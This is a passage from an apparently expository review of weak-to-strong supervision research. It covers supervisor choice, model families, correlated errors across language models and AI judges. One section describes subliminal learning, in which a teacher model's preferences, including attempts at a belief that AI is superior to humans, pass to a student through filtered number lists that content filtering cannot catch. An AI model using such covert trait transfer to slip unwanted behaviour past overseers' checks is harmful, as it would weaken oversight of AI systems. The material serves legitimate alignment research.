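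Other experiments in the paper support the role of noise without using the overlap measure. When the researchers added random errors to the training labels, PGR rose in the age, digit and film-review tasks, as the theory predicts if the student averages out noise that its supervisor has fitted. The real-model results are therefore evidence that noise reduction contributes to the gain, but they give little support to the claim that unlike features increase it. The support for that claim comes mainly from the formula and the simulations.

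### When the supervisor misses something

A supervisor can also be wrong because it lacks the features that the task needs. Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025) analyse this case in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They split each model's features into a main part, which is strong and consistent enough to carry over from the training questions to new ones, and a remainder. A model can use the remainder to memorise its training examples, but what it memorises has little effect on its answers to new questions.

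They measure harm by the gap between the trained student and the strong ceiling. The gap is the average squared difference between the two models' answers. With enough data, it depends on one quantity:

gap ≈ the part of the true answers that the supervisor's main features miss and the student's main features can express

The supervisor learns correctly from true labels the part of the task that its main features cover, and the student learns that part from the supervisor's labels. Those labels leave out whatever the supervisor's main features miss, so the student learns to leave it out too, even if it could have learned it from true labels. If the student's main features can't express the missing part either, a student trained on true labels (the strong ceiling) would also lack it, so the weak supervision does no extra harm.

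Their toy example uses one main feature per model. The student's feature is the true answer y itself, and the supervisor's is a mixture of y and an unrelated noise ζ, with 60% of its variance coming from y. Both y and ζ have variance 1. The supervisor's best use of its feature is to answer 0.6y + 0.49ζ, which makes two kinds of error:

| Part of the supervisor's error | Contribution to its error | What the student does |
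|---|---|---|
| It understates y by 0.4y | 0.16 | Copies it |
| It adds 0.49ζ | 0.24 | Drops it |

The supervisor's error is 0.40 and the student's is 0.16. The student can express any multiple of y, so it copies the supervisor's understatement of y. It doesn't copy ζ, because nothing in its main features corresponds to ζ. This removes 0.24 of the error, which is the misfit on new questions, as in the triangle.

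On the training questions, however, there is almost no misfit. Both models in the example also have a very large number of weak random features, and the student uses them to fit its supervisor's labels almost perfectly, including the ζ part. Statisticians call this benign overfitting because it doesn't affect the student's answers to new questions. Researchers therefore have to measure misfit on new questions, where a student that has memorised every wrong label may still avoid some of its supervisor's errors. Memorisation may not be as harmless in language models, since Burns and colleagues often saw accuracy fall as students began to fit their supervisors' mistakes.

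### A score that needs no true labels

Calculating the gap requires the true answers, so Xue and colleagues replace it with a worst case. Their score is the largest fraction of any possible pattern of answers that lies within the student's main features but outside the supervisor's. It is 0 when the supervisor covers everything the student can express, and approaches 1 when the student can express some pattern that the supervisor misses entirely.

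To calculate it, they run both models on the same unlabelled questions and record their features. They keep the features that vary the most, then work out which patterns of answers each model could produce from them. This requires choosing up to four settings, which determine the cut-off for keeping features and the allowance for the way training favours simple rules.

They tested the score in three experiments, each with one student and many supervisors, so a lower final error always meant a larger student gain. They used 52 language models in total, 50 as supervisors and two as students.

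| | Molecules | Text, final layer only | Text, full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student | MolBERT | NV-Embed-v2 | Qwen-7B |
| Supervisors | 150 small transformers | 22 embedding models | 28 small language models |
| Tasks | Three physical properties | Two sets of moral judgements | Science questions, product reviews, questions about short stories |
| Choice of score settings | The same for all three tasks | The same for both tasks | Best of 98 combinations for each task |
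| Rank correlation of score with student error | Strong | Strong | Strong, and about 0.6 with the worst settings |

Transformers are the type of network behind most language models, and embedding models turn a text into a list of numbers. Rank correlation compares two orderings, and a value of 1 means the supervisors came in the same order on both. All the correlations were in the predicted direction, with students doing worse when their supervisors missed more of what the students could express. The correlations were clearly weaker in some settings of the experiment that trained only the final layer on text.

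The score also predicted the student's error better than the supervisor's size did. The 150 transformers came in three sizes, each pretrained for between 1 and 50 passes through the data, and some of the smallest produced better students than some with twice the width. Among the smaller language models, the student's error had little relationship with size but still tracked the score closely.

There are several reasons to discount the result. In the full fine-tuning experiment, the researchers chose settings by how well the score matched errors they had already measured, which requires true labels and trained students. A developer without these would have to guess the settings, so a correlation of about 0.6 is the better guide to what they could expect. With only 28 supervisors, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 0.3 to 0.8. The 150 transformers also provide fewer than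 150 independent tests, because models of the same size with nearly the same amount of pretraining are probably very similar.

The comparison with size also leaves out the most obvious alternative predictor, the supervisor's own accuracy. A supervisor with better features would usually be more accurate and have a better score, and its student would do better for both reasons. Xue and colleagues don't report whether the score predicts anything beyond accuracy. Measuring accuracy takes true labels, so a score that only stood in for accuracy would still be useful if it didn't need labels, but it wouldn't show that the relationship between the two models matters.

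### Noise and missing signal together

These two theories seem to imply opposite choices of supervisor. *Discrepancies are Virtue* favours a supervisor whose features overlap little with the student's, while Xue and colleagues favour one whose features cover the student's. A supervisor that covered all the student's features would score best under Xue and colleagues' theory but would also have the largest possible overlap with the student.

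The theories are easier to reconcile because they describe different sources of error. *Discrepancies are Virtue* assumes that both models can express the true answers almost perfectly, so the errors come from noise. Xue and colleagues assume there is enough data for the noise in the main features to average out, so the remaining error comes from missing signal. Real supervisors have both kinds of error, and their relative size depends largely on how many true labels the supervisor was trained on.

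Suppose a student uses 100 directions and the true answers depend equally on 10 of them. The true answers and the noise in the true labels each have variance 1. Each of three possible supervisors uses 200 directions. The student has unlimited weak labels, so it copies noise only in the directions it shares with its supervisor and leaves out any signal the supervisor misses.

| Supervisor | Directions shared with the student | Relevant directions covered | Student's error with 301 true labels for the supervisor | Student's error with 10,201 |
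|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 100 | 10 of 10 | 1.0 | 0.01 |
| K | 5 | 5 of 10 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| L | 10 | 10 of 10 | 0.1 | 0.001 |

Supervisor K misses half the signal, which adds 0.5 to the error however much data K has. Supervisor J captures all of the signal but passes on noise in all 100 of the student's directions. When true labels are scarce, J's student is no better than one that always gives the average answer, and K's student is more accurate. When true labels are plentiful, J's noise almost disappears and its student is far better than K's. In this example, the advice to choose a supervisor unlike the student holds only when true labels are scarce.

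Supervisor L is best in both cases because it shares only the features that the answer depends on. Neither theory's simple measure would identify it as best. The label-free method gives L and K the worst score, 1, because each misses some of the student's directions completely, and it gives J the best score. Counting shared directions favours K slightly over L. Only true labels can show which directions are relevant. Li and Cai show a similar limit with a different argument, proving that unlabelled data can't always determine the best mixture of supervisors.

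The same distinction helps to interpret error overlap. When the supervisor is wrong and the initial student is right, measures such as CAPA count the question as a difference between them. The student can ignore the supervisor's error if it is noise that the student's features can't express, but may learn to make it too if it comes from missing signal. CAPA is equally low in both cases, so it can't distinguish harmless errors from damaging ones.

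This may also explain why dissimilar supervisors seem to help on average. Goel and colleagues' results imply that students learn their supervisors' corrections more readily than their supervisors' mistakes. Correct answers often follow a rule that the student's features can express, while many of a small model's mistakes do not. But this difference would disappear if the supervisor's mistakes were systematic and easy for the student to learn, however different the two models were.

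### Full fine-tuning and written answers

Both theories assume that the student's features are fixed and that only a linear rule on top of them is trained. They extend this to full fine-tuning by arguing that a large pretrained network changes so little during training that it behaves approximately like a linear model. The features in that approximation are gradients, which measure how the output responds to a small change in each parameter.

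The tests with full fine-tuning point in the same direction as the theories. *Discrepancies are Virtue* fine-tuned a language model called ELECTRA on film reviews with four small BERT models as supervisors, and PGR was higher for supervisors with proportionally less estimated overlap. The overlap estimate compares samples of the two networks' gradients, so it again has no natural way to match their features. Xue and colleagues instead used the pretrained model's activations across all its layers, which they describe as a simple heuristic. Features from the last layer alone gave worse results, so how well the score works depends on which layers the features come from.

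If fine-tuning changes the features, it can also change which errors the student copies. In the house example, a student that learned to recognise door colours could reproduce supervisor G's mistake in full. This would be consistent with the early rise and later fall in accuracy that Burns and colleagues observed. It would also mean that measuring the pretrained features isn't enough to fully predict the outcome, because the length of training matters too.

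A student can also gain without having different features from its supervisor. In Zeinalpour and Najafi's 2026 result, where the two have equal capacity, the student can avoid some of the supervisor's errors because its training is limited, even if it could have copied them with more training.

The theory fits written answers less well. In both analyses, a model gives one number for each question, and the distance between two models is the average squared difference between their numbers. A paragraph or a computer program has no such number. Each word depends on the words before it, so one early mistake can change everything that follows. Neither theory defines what it would mean to copy part of a supervisor's error in such a text, and neither set of experiments includes a task with written answers.

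## Does a supervisor from another model family do better?

In experiments by Goel and colleagues, students learned about as much from supervisors in their own model family as from most others. A model family is a group of models that one developer released under one name, such as Google's Gemma or Alibaba's Qwen, usually with shared training text and a common design. Family would be a convenient guide for choosing a supervisor if dissimilar supervisors produce better students, because developers know who made each model but seldom know how far two models' internal features overlap. Research on subliminal learning, in which a model trained on a near-copy's output picks up traits unrelated to the output's content, gives a separate reason to avoid supervisors very closely related to the student.

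### What a family shares

Different developers collect and filter text differently, so a subject that is common in one model's training data may be rare in another's. They also choose different network designs and different ways of splitting text into tokens, the word pieces that a language model reads and writes. Any of these differences could lead the models to make different mistakes. A supervisor from another family may make more errors that the student doesn't copy, but it may also miss more of what the student needs to learn.

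Pretraining begins from random starting weights. Small and large models in the same family usually have different starting weights because their networks have different shapes, so same-family pairs in weak-to-strong training mainly share data and design.

### Twelve pairs compared

Goel and colleagues' 12 supervisor–student pairs allow a direct comparison between students from the supervisor's own family and students from other families, since three of the four supervisors had a student from their own family. The table shows how often each student correctly answered test questions that its supervisor got right and the strong ceiling got wrong.

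| Supervisor | Gemma 2 9B student | Qwen2.5 7B student | Llama 3.1 8B student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 45.2% (same family) | 34.9% | 40.1% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 47.1% | 36.9% (same family) | 39.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 46.2% | 36.2% | 41.7% (same family) |
| Phi-2 | 50.2% | 44.2% | 44.2% |

The three same-family pairs average 41.3% and the nine cross-family pairs average 42.5%. This small difference comes entirely from Microsoft's Phi-2, which had no student from its own family. Without Phi-2, the cross-family average falls to 40.7%, slightly below the same-family average. This comparison is fairer because each of the three remaining families supplies one supervisor and one student, so an unusually good supervisor or student affects both averages equally.

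The direction also varied between students. The Gemma student took up one to two percentage points less from its own family than from the other two, while the Qwen and Llama students took up one to two points more. Chance could easily produce gaps of this size. Across all pairs, the supervisor alone was right on an average of about 2.9% of the roughly 75,000 test questions. At that rate, each figure in the table rests on about 2,200 questions, and sampling error alone gives a margin of about 2 points either way. The choice of student mattered much more, as Gemma averaged 47% and Qwen 38%.

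These percentages measure how readily students learned what only the supervisor knew, but they don't measure how much of that knowledge there was. A supervisor from another family could still be the better choice if it were right on more of the questions that the student would miss. But on any one task, similarity hardly varied between the 12 pairs, so changing the supervisor's family barely changed how much its mistakes overlapped with the student's.

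### What Phi-2 does and does not show

Phi-2 gave the highest figure for every student, 2.5 to 7.3 points above the next best supervisor. Microsoft says it pretrained Phi-2 on a mixture of synthetic text, written with one of OpenAI's models, and web pages filtered for quality. Many language models are trained mostly on web text, so this mixture could have given Phi-2 knowledge that the students lacked.

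The other results for Phi-2 make this explanation less convincing. The next table shows how often students gave their supervisor's answer when the supervisor and the strong ceiling disagreed.

| Supervisor | Test questions, supervisor right | Test questions, supervisor wrong | Training questions, supervisor right | Training questions, supervisor wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same family as the student | 41% | 27% | 61% | 45% |
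| Another family, except Phi-2 | 41% | 27% | 59% | 44% |
| Phi-2 | 46% | 31% | 58% | 42% |

On test questions, students gave Phi-2's answer more often both when it was right and when it was wrong. If Phi-2 disagreed with the ceiling as often as the average supervisor, the extra correct answers would raise accuracy by about 0.2 points and the extra mistakes would lower it by about 0.3. Phi-2's actual rate of disagreement may differ, so this isn't an estimate of its effect on accuracy, but it shows that a student that adopts more of its supervisor's answers need not be more accurate.

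On training questions, students followed Phi-2 slightly less than they followed other supervisors. They may have memorised fewer of Phi-2's labels and learned more rules that applied to new questions. The questions may also explain some of the difference, since each supervisor gets a different set right and wrong.

Results from one supervisor can't separate these possibilities. Phi-2 differs from the other supervisors in developer, training data and size, and probably in how confident its labels were. Its three results are also not independent tests of synthetic training text, because they share a supervisor. It would be useful to have Phi-2 supervise a larger model from its own family, such as Phi-4. If that student also took up an unusually large share, the cause would probably be Phi-2 itself. If the advantage disappeared, the difference between families would be a more likely explanation.

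### Supervision across families in other experiments

Weak-to-strong gains don't require the supervisor and student to come from the same model family. In a 2024 replication, researchers at the non-profit EleutherAI used a Qwen1.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters to supervise a Llama 3 model with 8 billion. They trained the student for up to three passes over the data and chose the stopping point by how well the student predicted the supervisor's labels on held-out questions, so this choice required no true labels.

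They scored the models by ROC AUC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The supervisor, student and ceiling all scored above 0.999 on four of the 25 datasets, so there was almost no gap to recover. PGR was positive on the other 21.

The researchers also tested the auxiliary confidence loss that Goel and colleagues later used in all their runs. It did better than ordinary training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.135). At these model sizes, the choice of loss may not matter much for average performance.

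No Llama model acted as the initial supervisor, so the results can't show whether Qwen was a better choice than a Llama model would have been. Another EleutherAI experiment comes closer to testing a very similar supervisor. The trained student relabelled its own training questions, and a fresh copy of the same Llama model then learned from the new labels. Two rounds of this brought no consistent improvement, as we would expect if a supervisor built from the same model had little to add. The researchers suggest that ordinary weak-to-strong training may already bring out almost everything the strong model knows about these tasks.

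Many weak-to-strong experiments have used a supervisor and student from the same family. Burns and colleagues used models from a single OpenAI series, and Anthropic more recently used Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat to supervise Qwen3-4B-Base. Two Anthropic researchers spent seven days refining four existing methods and recovered 23% of the performance gap. Anthropic's supervisor was similar to EleutherAI's, but the student, tasks and measures differed, so comparing the two results doesn't isolate the effect of family. The two Qwen models also come from different generations, so they may share less data and design than their common name suggests.

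Existing results might allow a first test with little extra work. In Xue and colleagues' experiment on representations, 28 small language models supervised the same Qwen student. Researchers could group those supervisors by developer and compare supervisors of similar accuracy across groups. With so few supervisors, the test would detect only a large family effect.

### Subliminal learning

Alex Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning in 2025. The usual experiment has four steps:

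1. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love a particular animal, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. They discard any output that contains anything other than numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining lists, without the instruction about the animal.
4. They repeatedly ask the new model for its favourite animal.

The student often names the teacher's favorite animal, although its training data contained only numbers. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5 7B and 10,000 number lists per dataset. When the teacher's favorite animal was the wolf, the share of the student's answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%.

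The effect was sensitive to training details. One was LoRA's rank, a setting that limits how complex a change it can make to the model. Rank 32 gave the 50.4%, but rank 2 gave 1.0% and rank 512 gave 10.3%. The result also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. The model had trained under a prompt that called it Qwen, and when the researchers removed that prompt before asking about animals, wolves appeared in only 12.9% of answers. They found no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1. In *Subliminal Steering* (2026), instructing the teacher this way had a meaningful effect in only one of four models, and it failed for a more complex belief such as "AI is superior to humans".

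Nief and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when they fine-tuned all the model's parameters, and concluded that it was a side effect of LoRA. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) later produced the effect with full fine-tuning in Pythia-160M, a small language model. LoRA is therefore not essential, though it may affect the strength of the transfer.

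### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues attributed the effect to the teacher and student starting from the same parameters. Fine-tuning the student to match the teacher's outputs tends to move its parameters in the direction the teacher's moved, even when the outputs concern something else.

A toy model with two parameters, u and v, shows how this can happen. Its number output is u + v, and its liking for wolves is 2u + v. Training a teacher to like wolves raises u by 2 and v by 1, which raises its liking for wolves by 5 and, as a side effect, its number output by 3. A student with the same starting point then trains only to match the teacher's number output. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes u and v equally here, so each rises by 1.5. The student's number output now matches the teacher's, and its liking for wolves has risen by 4.5.

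In another model, the same two outputs could depend on the parameters differently. If the preference for wolves were u − v, raising both parameters by 1.5 would match the teacher's numbers without changing the preference. Real models have far more parameters and more complicated connections between outputs, so a different starting point weakens the argument for transfer but doesn't rule transfer out.

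Tang and colleagues tested how much each kind of similarity between teacher and student matters. They trained teachers and students from Pythia and OLMo, two openly documented model families, under many combinations of training settings. They measured the probability each student gave to its teacher's preferred animal, then counted the students that scored above every control student. The controls had learned from number lists written by a model with no added preference.

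| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order of training data | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order of training data | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
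| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

The 14% for Pythia and OLMo is still more than chance would produce, since randomly reshuffling the results rarely gave more than about 4%. Some transfer therefore occurs between different models, but it is much weaker than transfer between copies of one model. The pattern was less sharp in OLMo, where the share was 86% for the same model, 37% for models with the same starting weights but different training text, and 48% for models with the same text but different starting weights.

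Much of the signal in Pythia came from how often the teacher used each number. Tang and colleagues counted the first number in each of the teacher's lists, then built new lists by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. These lists still passed on 40–92% of the preference in Pythia models, but only 5–36% in OLMo. Filtering out mentions of the animal can't remove this signal, because each number is harmless on its own.

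### What this means for choosing a supervisor

A weak supervisor is smaller than its student, so the rows for Pythia models of different sizes and for Pythia and OLMo are the most relevant. Transfer was weak in both, at 18% within the family and 14% between families. Subliminal learning is therefore only a modest reason to choose a small supervisor from another family. It would be a much stronger reason not to use a fine-tuned copy of the strong model as the supervisor. EleutherAI's relabelling experiment used such a supervisor, a student that produced labels for a fresh copy of the model it came from.

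The risk isn't negligible for models of different sizes, because the largest increase in that group was 44.8 points. Tang and colleagues also found that transfer between two models could be much stronger in one direction than the other. CAPA gives a pair the same score whichever model is the supervisor, so it can't predict this difference.

It is unclear how far these results apply to yes-or-no labels. A list of numbers gives the teacher many more chances to reveal a preference than a single probability does. Preferences transferred more consistently, and with less training, when teachers supplied full probabilities for the next token instead of number lists. A supervisor's "0.8 likely to be correct" contains far less information than those full probabilities. But Tang and colleagues cite two other 2026 studies in which preferences passed between model families through ordinary text, after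 researchers had filtered it. A supervisor that writes whole answers may therefore pose more risk than one that only marks them, even if it comes from another family.

Measuring accuracy would not reveal an unwanted trait of this kind. A developer could train a control student on labels from an otherwise similar supervisor without the trait and compare how the two students behave on unrelated questions, but this would detect only the traits the developer thinks to look for.

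### Is an unfamiliar model's writing harder to learn from?

A language model gives higher probability to text that resembles its own writing, so it changes less when it learns to reproduce such text. This could give supervisors from the student's own family an advantage that offsets any benefit of using a supervisor with different knowledge.

Experiments with yes-or-no labels barely test the idea, because the supervisor doesn't write any text. Goel and colleagues' training questions provide only weak evidence. All three students reproduced slightly more of the correct answers that only the supervisor knew when the supervisor came from their own family. The advantage over the average for supervisors from the other two families was 0.6 points for Gemma, 1.9 for Llama and 3.8 for Qwen. The supervisors' mistakes showed no such consistent pattern, and the small advantage on correct answers didn't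 carry over reliably to test questions.

When a student trains on a supervisor's written answers, it learns from the supervisor's wording as well as its knowledge. On-policy distillation is one way to reduce the effect of wording, because the student writes the text and the teacher only supplies its full probabilities for each next token. Tang and colleagues found that this method needed less training to pass on a preference than number lists did. They attribute the difference to the richer information in the probabilities, and their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the text being familiar to the student.

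This method is also harder to use across families, because two models may split the same sentence into different tokens. Tang and colleagues therefore compared probabilities only for tokens with the same ID in both vocabularies, which discards part of the teacher's information.

A cleaner test would train two copies of the same student on answers from a supervisor of another family. One copy would learn from the original answers, and the other from versions that the student's own base model had reworded. Researchers would have to check that the rewording left each final answer and step of reasoning unchanged, since a strong model might correct the supervisor's mistakes while rewording. If the second copy did better, unfamiliar wording would be a disadvantage of choosing a supervisor from another family. The test should also count how many of the supervisor's mistakes each copy learned, because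 a student may pick up errors more easily from text that is easier to learn from.

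## Do models trained on similar data share blind spots?

Language models from different developers make many of the same mistakes, and the overlap is larger among more accurate models. This could help explain why supervisors from other model families were almost as similar to their students as supervisors from the same family. Shared training text is a plausible cause, since most developers draw heavily on the public web. But the studies that found this didn't measure how much training text the models had in common, and some of the overlap comes from flawed test questions and tempting wrong answers.

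### Stronger models make more similar mistakes

Goel and colleagues compared 130 openly available models from developers including Google, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba. They used the models' answers to two tests, which Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had published. MMLU-Pro has difficult questions in 14 subjects, most with ten options. BIG-Bench Hard has reasoning and language tasks, 23 of which could be treated as multiple choice.

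"Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight" sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and averaged each model's CAPA scores with the other models in its group. The average included only pairs from different developers, because one developer's models are often built from one another. This rule misses some related models. For example, Mistral-NeMo-Minitron counts as an Nvidia model, although its name suggests it was built from a Mistral model.

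CAPA rose with accuracy on both tests, including in all 14 MMLU-Pro subjects and most BIG-Bench Hard tasks. The BIG-Bench Hard results were noisier because no task had more than 250 questions. Error consistency, which does not use the models' confidence, also rose. Jensen-Shannon distance showed no clear trend, possibly because stronger models are more confident, which makes their disagreements look larger on that scale.

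Part of the rise is almost unavoidable, because models need some knowledge before they can make systematic mistakes. The smallest models, such as a Pythia model with 160 million parameters, probably do little better than guess on ten-option questions, and two models that guess agree only by chance. This could explain an increase between the weakest and middling models, but not an increase among models that already do well.

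The trend also comes from comparing models of similar accuracy that had not been fine-tuned on the test, unlike a weak supervisor and its much larger student. If strong models make more similar mistakes, supervisors and students may also come to share more of them, but Goel and colleagues didn't test weak-to-strong pairs at different levels of ability.

### Difficulty, instruction tuning and design

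If models looked alike mainly because they all fail the same hard questions, similarity should be much higher on hard questions. Goel and colleagues graded each question by the share of models that got it right, and found that CAPA was nearly the same at every difficulty level, with a slight rise on the hardest questions. They conclude that difficulty is not a significant cause of the trend. However, their check averages over weak and strong models. A more direct check would test whether similarity still rises with accuracy among questions of equal difficulty.

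The trend was steeper among instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further to follow users' requests, than among base models. Goel and colleagues suggest this is because developers use similar instruction data. Confidence may also contribute, since they found that instruction-tuned models were overconfident in their multiple-choice answers, and CAPA gives higher scores to confident models even when the overlap in their mistakes is the same. Error consistency rose as well, so confidence can't account for the whole trend, but it could account for some of the difference between base and tuned models.

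They also tested whether a different network design makes a model less similar to others. Transformers look back over all the earlier tokens, while Mamba models update a running summary as they read. Falcon's developer has released 7-billion-parameter models of both kinds. The table shows their CAPA scores with each other and with two other transformers of similar size.

| Pair | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
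|---|---|---|
| Falcon Mamba and Falcon transformer | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Falcon Mamba and Llama 3.1 8B | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Falcon Mamba and Mistral 7B | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Falcon transformer and Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| Falcon transformer and Mistral 7B | 0.02 | 0.16 |

Goel and colleagues read these figures as a sign that design may matter less than training data and fine-tuning. The two Falcon models were the most similar pair among the base models. But in both columns, the Mamba model was less than half as similar to Llama and Mistral as the Falcon transformer was. Among the tuned models, the Falcon transformer was also closer to Llama and Mistral than to the Mamba model. Going by these figures, changing the design reduces similarity, but one Mamba model in two versions is too little evidence to say by how much.

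### Choosing the same wrong answer

Two models can share a blind spot by failing on the same questions, and they can also choose the same wrong answers to those questions. CAPA combines these two kinds of overlap. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) isolated the second in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* by counting how often two models gave the same answer to questions both got wrong.

On the Hugging Face leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, two models that both answered a question wrong gave the same answer 42.3% of the time on average, compared with 12.7% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On Helm, Stanford University's leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions, the average was 60%, compared with a third for random choice. Every pair of models on the first leaderboard and 97.5% of pairs on the second matched more often than random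 choice would predict.

Some pairs of models gave almost entirely the same wrong answers. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, which were about 22% of the test. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two models.

They then estimated how much different features of a pair add to the matching rate. In the table, a typical difference is one standard deviation.

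| Feature of the pair | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Same developer | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 points | Not available |
| Sizes further apart by a typical difference | −2.2 points | Not available |
| Both models more accurate than average by a typical difference | +5.0 points | +13.6 points |
| Share of variation that all the features explain | 34% | 61% |

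Accuracy therefore matters even between models with different developers and designs. On Helm it matters far more than having the same developer. The Hugging Face figures for architecture are harder to interpret because that leaderboard includes many fine-tuned versions of popular models, so two models with the same architecture may also have started from the same trained parameters.

The leaderboard analysis leaves most of the variation between Hugging Face pairs unexplained. It also doesn't measure training data directly, and developer and architecture are at best rough proxies for it.

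Bradley's earlier study, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), found a smaller excess on the same kind of question. It compared 37 models on MMLU-Pro and found that every pair chose matching wrong answers more often than chance. The typical pair was 13 standard deviations above chance, but the standard deviation shrinks as the number of questions grows. With ten options per question and about 4,600 questions that both models got wrong, 13 standard deviations is only about 6 percentage points. Kim and colleagues' average was 30 points above chance. The two studies used different models and different sets of published answers, so the size of the effect evidently depends a lot on which models researchers compare and how they collect the answers.

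### Tempting answers and faulty answer keys

Two models can choose the same wrong answer far more often than random choice would produce without any special connection between them, because test writers try to make wrong options tempting and some tempt more than others. If one of the three wrong options on each Helm question attracted about three quarters of the models that missed the question, two models choosing independently would match about 60% of the time (0.75² + 0.125² + 0.125² ≈ 0.59), which is the rate Kim and colleagues observed.

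Bradley found a strong pull of this kind in one model, OpenAI's GPT-4o. He gave it nine reading questions without the passages they referred to, 1,200 times each. On three of them, it chose the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time. When he removed the questions too and left only the options, it still strongly preferred particular ones.

Models can also appear to share mistakes when the answer key is faulty. Bradley found seven MMLU-Pro questions on which at least 36 of the 37 models chose the same supposedly wrong answer. In six of them, the official answer was wrong or more than one option was correct.

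Seven questions out of 12,000 hardly matter for weak models, but faulty keys make up a growing share of a model's recorded errors as it improves. On a test where 3% of the keys are wrong, two models whose real mistakes are unrelated would have an error consistency of 0.03 if each is really right on 50% of the questions, and 0.21 if each is right on 90%. The faulty keys alone would make similarity appear to rise with accuracy.

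This probably explains little of the trend that Goel and colleagues found on MMLU-Pro, where even a 70-billion-parameter Llama answered only about half the questions correctly. It matters more for newer models that get most of a test right. Before measuring shared mistakes among these models, researchers should check the questions on which nearly all of them disagree with the answer key.

Leaked test questions would affect the two measures differently. Models trained on a question and its answer will tend to get it right, which raises CAPA because it counts shared right answers as well as shared wrong ones. Leakage can't directly raise the rate at which models' wrong answers match, so it is a poor explanation for what Kim and colleagues found.

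### Models that write alike fail alike

Tieman and Markou, whose study linked shared wrong answers to similarities in models' free text, allowed for tempting answers by using other models as a baseline. Their 38 models include recent ones such as GPT-5.6. Each model answered every question five times, which gives 25 pairings of answers per question for each pair of models. They calculated:

shared failure = pairings with the same wrong answer ÷ pairings in which at least one answer is wrong

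If e₁ and e₂ are the two models' error rates, the expected value for unrelated models is:

chance level = [e₁ × e₂ ÷ (e₁ + e₂ − e₁ × e₂)] × probability that two wrong answers match

The corrected score is the excess over chance divided by the largest possible excess, as in error consistency. For example, if two models are each wrong 40% of the time, by chance both should be wrong on 16% of questions and at least one on 64%. If their wrong answers match 60% of the time when both are wrong, the chance level is 0.16 × 0.6 ÷ 0.64 = 15%.

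Like error consistency, the corrected score doesn't account for some questions being harder than others, so a positive score on its own could reflect either shared blind spots or shared difficulty. Comparisons between pairs are more informative because all the models answered the same questions. The average corrected score was 0.17 for the pairs whose free text was most alike and 0.09 for the fifth of pairs whose text differed most. The relationship between text similarity and the corrected score was strongest on two of the hardest tests, Humanity's Last Exam and the graduate-level science test GPQA-Diamond.

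They describe their measure as capturing differences in the processes that generate the models' text, but they infer those differences from the text itself, without records of how developers made the models. Two models could write alike because they pretrained on the same web pages, because their developers bought similar instruction data, or because one learned from the other's output. The result makes it more plausible that shared mistakes have a common origin, but it can't identify that origin.

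The source of the overlap would matter when choosing a supervisor. If the overlap came from the public web, a supervisor pretrained on unusual text might contribute something new. If it came from models training on one another's outputs, a developer would need to know which other models each one had learned from, and couldn't reliably infer this from a model's name or maker.

### Three forecasters with one set of errors?

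In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) compared models' errors on real events instead of test questions. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each estimated the probability of a yes on 568 yes-or-no questions that people had forecast on the website Metaculus. A model's error was its forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The pairwise correlations between the three models' errors were 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74.

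Spiro concludes that the three models, from three companies, work as "a single oracle with noise". Some questions had resolved before the models finished training, so the models might have seen the answers. When he removed the 154 questions on which this seemed likely, the average correlation barely changed, from 0.77 to 0.78.

The correlations are much weaker evidence than they appear, because both forecasters' errors on a question are calculated from the same outcome. If an event happens and both thought it unlikely, both errors are large and negative, whatever their reasons. Suppose two forecasters independently give a random number between 0 and 1 for every question, and half of the events happen. The outcome has a variance of 1/4 and each forecast a variance of 1/12, so the correlation between their errors is 1/4 ÷ (1/4 + 1/12) = 0.75, about the same as for GPT-4o and Gemini.

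Spiro compares his result with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, taken from earlier research. The comparison is fair only if that research calculated errors the same way. A better test would correlate the models' forecasts separately for events that happened and events that didn't, which removes the shared outcome from the calculation.

Kim and colleagues' third dataset has a milder form of the same problem. Twenty models rated how well résumés suited job advertisements. Kim and colleagues subtracted a person's rating from each model's and found that the differences had a correlation of about 0.65 for a typical pair of models. Any quirk in the person's rating appears in both models' differences and raises the correlation.

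Spiro also found, without relying on these correlations, that all three models overestimated the chance that events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. That could be a shared bias towards yes, but a forecaster who always answered 50% would show a similar overestimate if most of the events didn't happen.

### AI judges favour models like themselves

Developers increasingly use one language model to judge whether another model's answer is correct. Without a reference answer, the judge has to rely on its own knowledge, so it tends to approve wrong answers that it would have given itself.

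Kim and colleagues examined this by treating one model's multiple-choice answers as the answer key for all the others. The score that a model gets from such a judge differs from its real accuracy by:

inflation = (both wrong with the same answer) − (only the judged model right)

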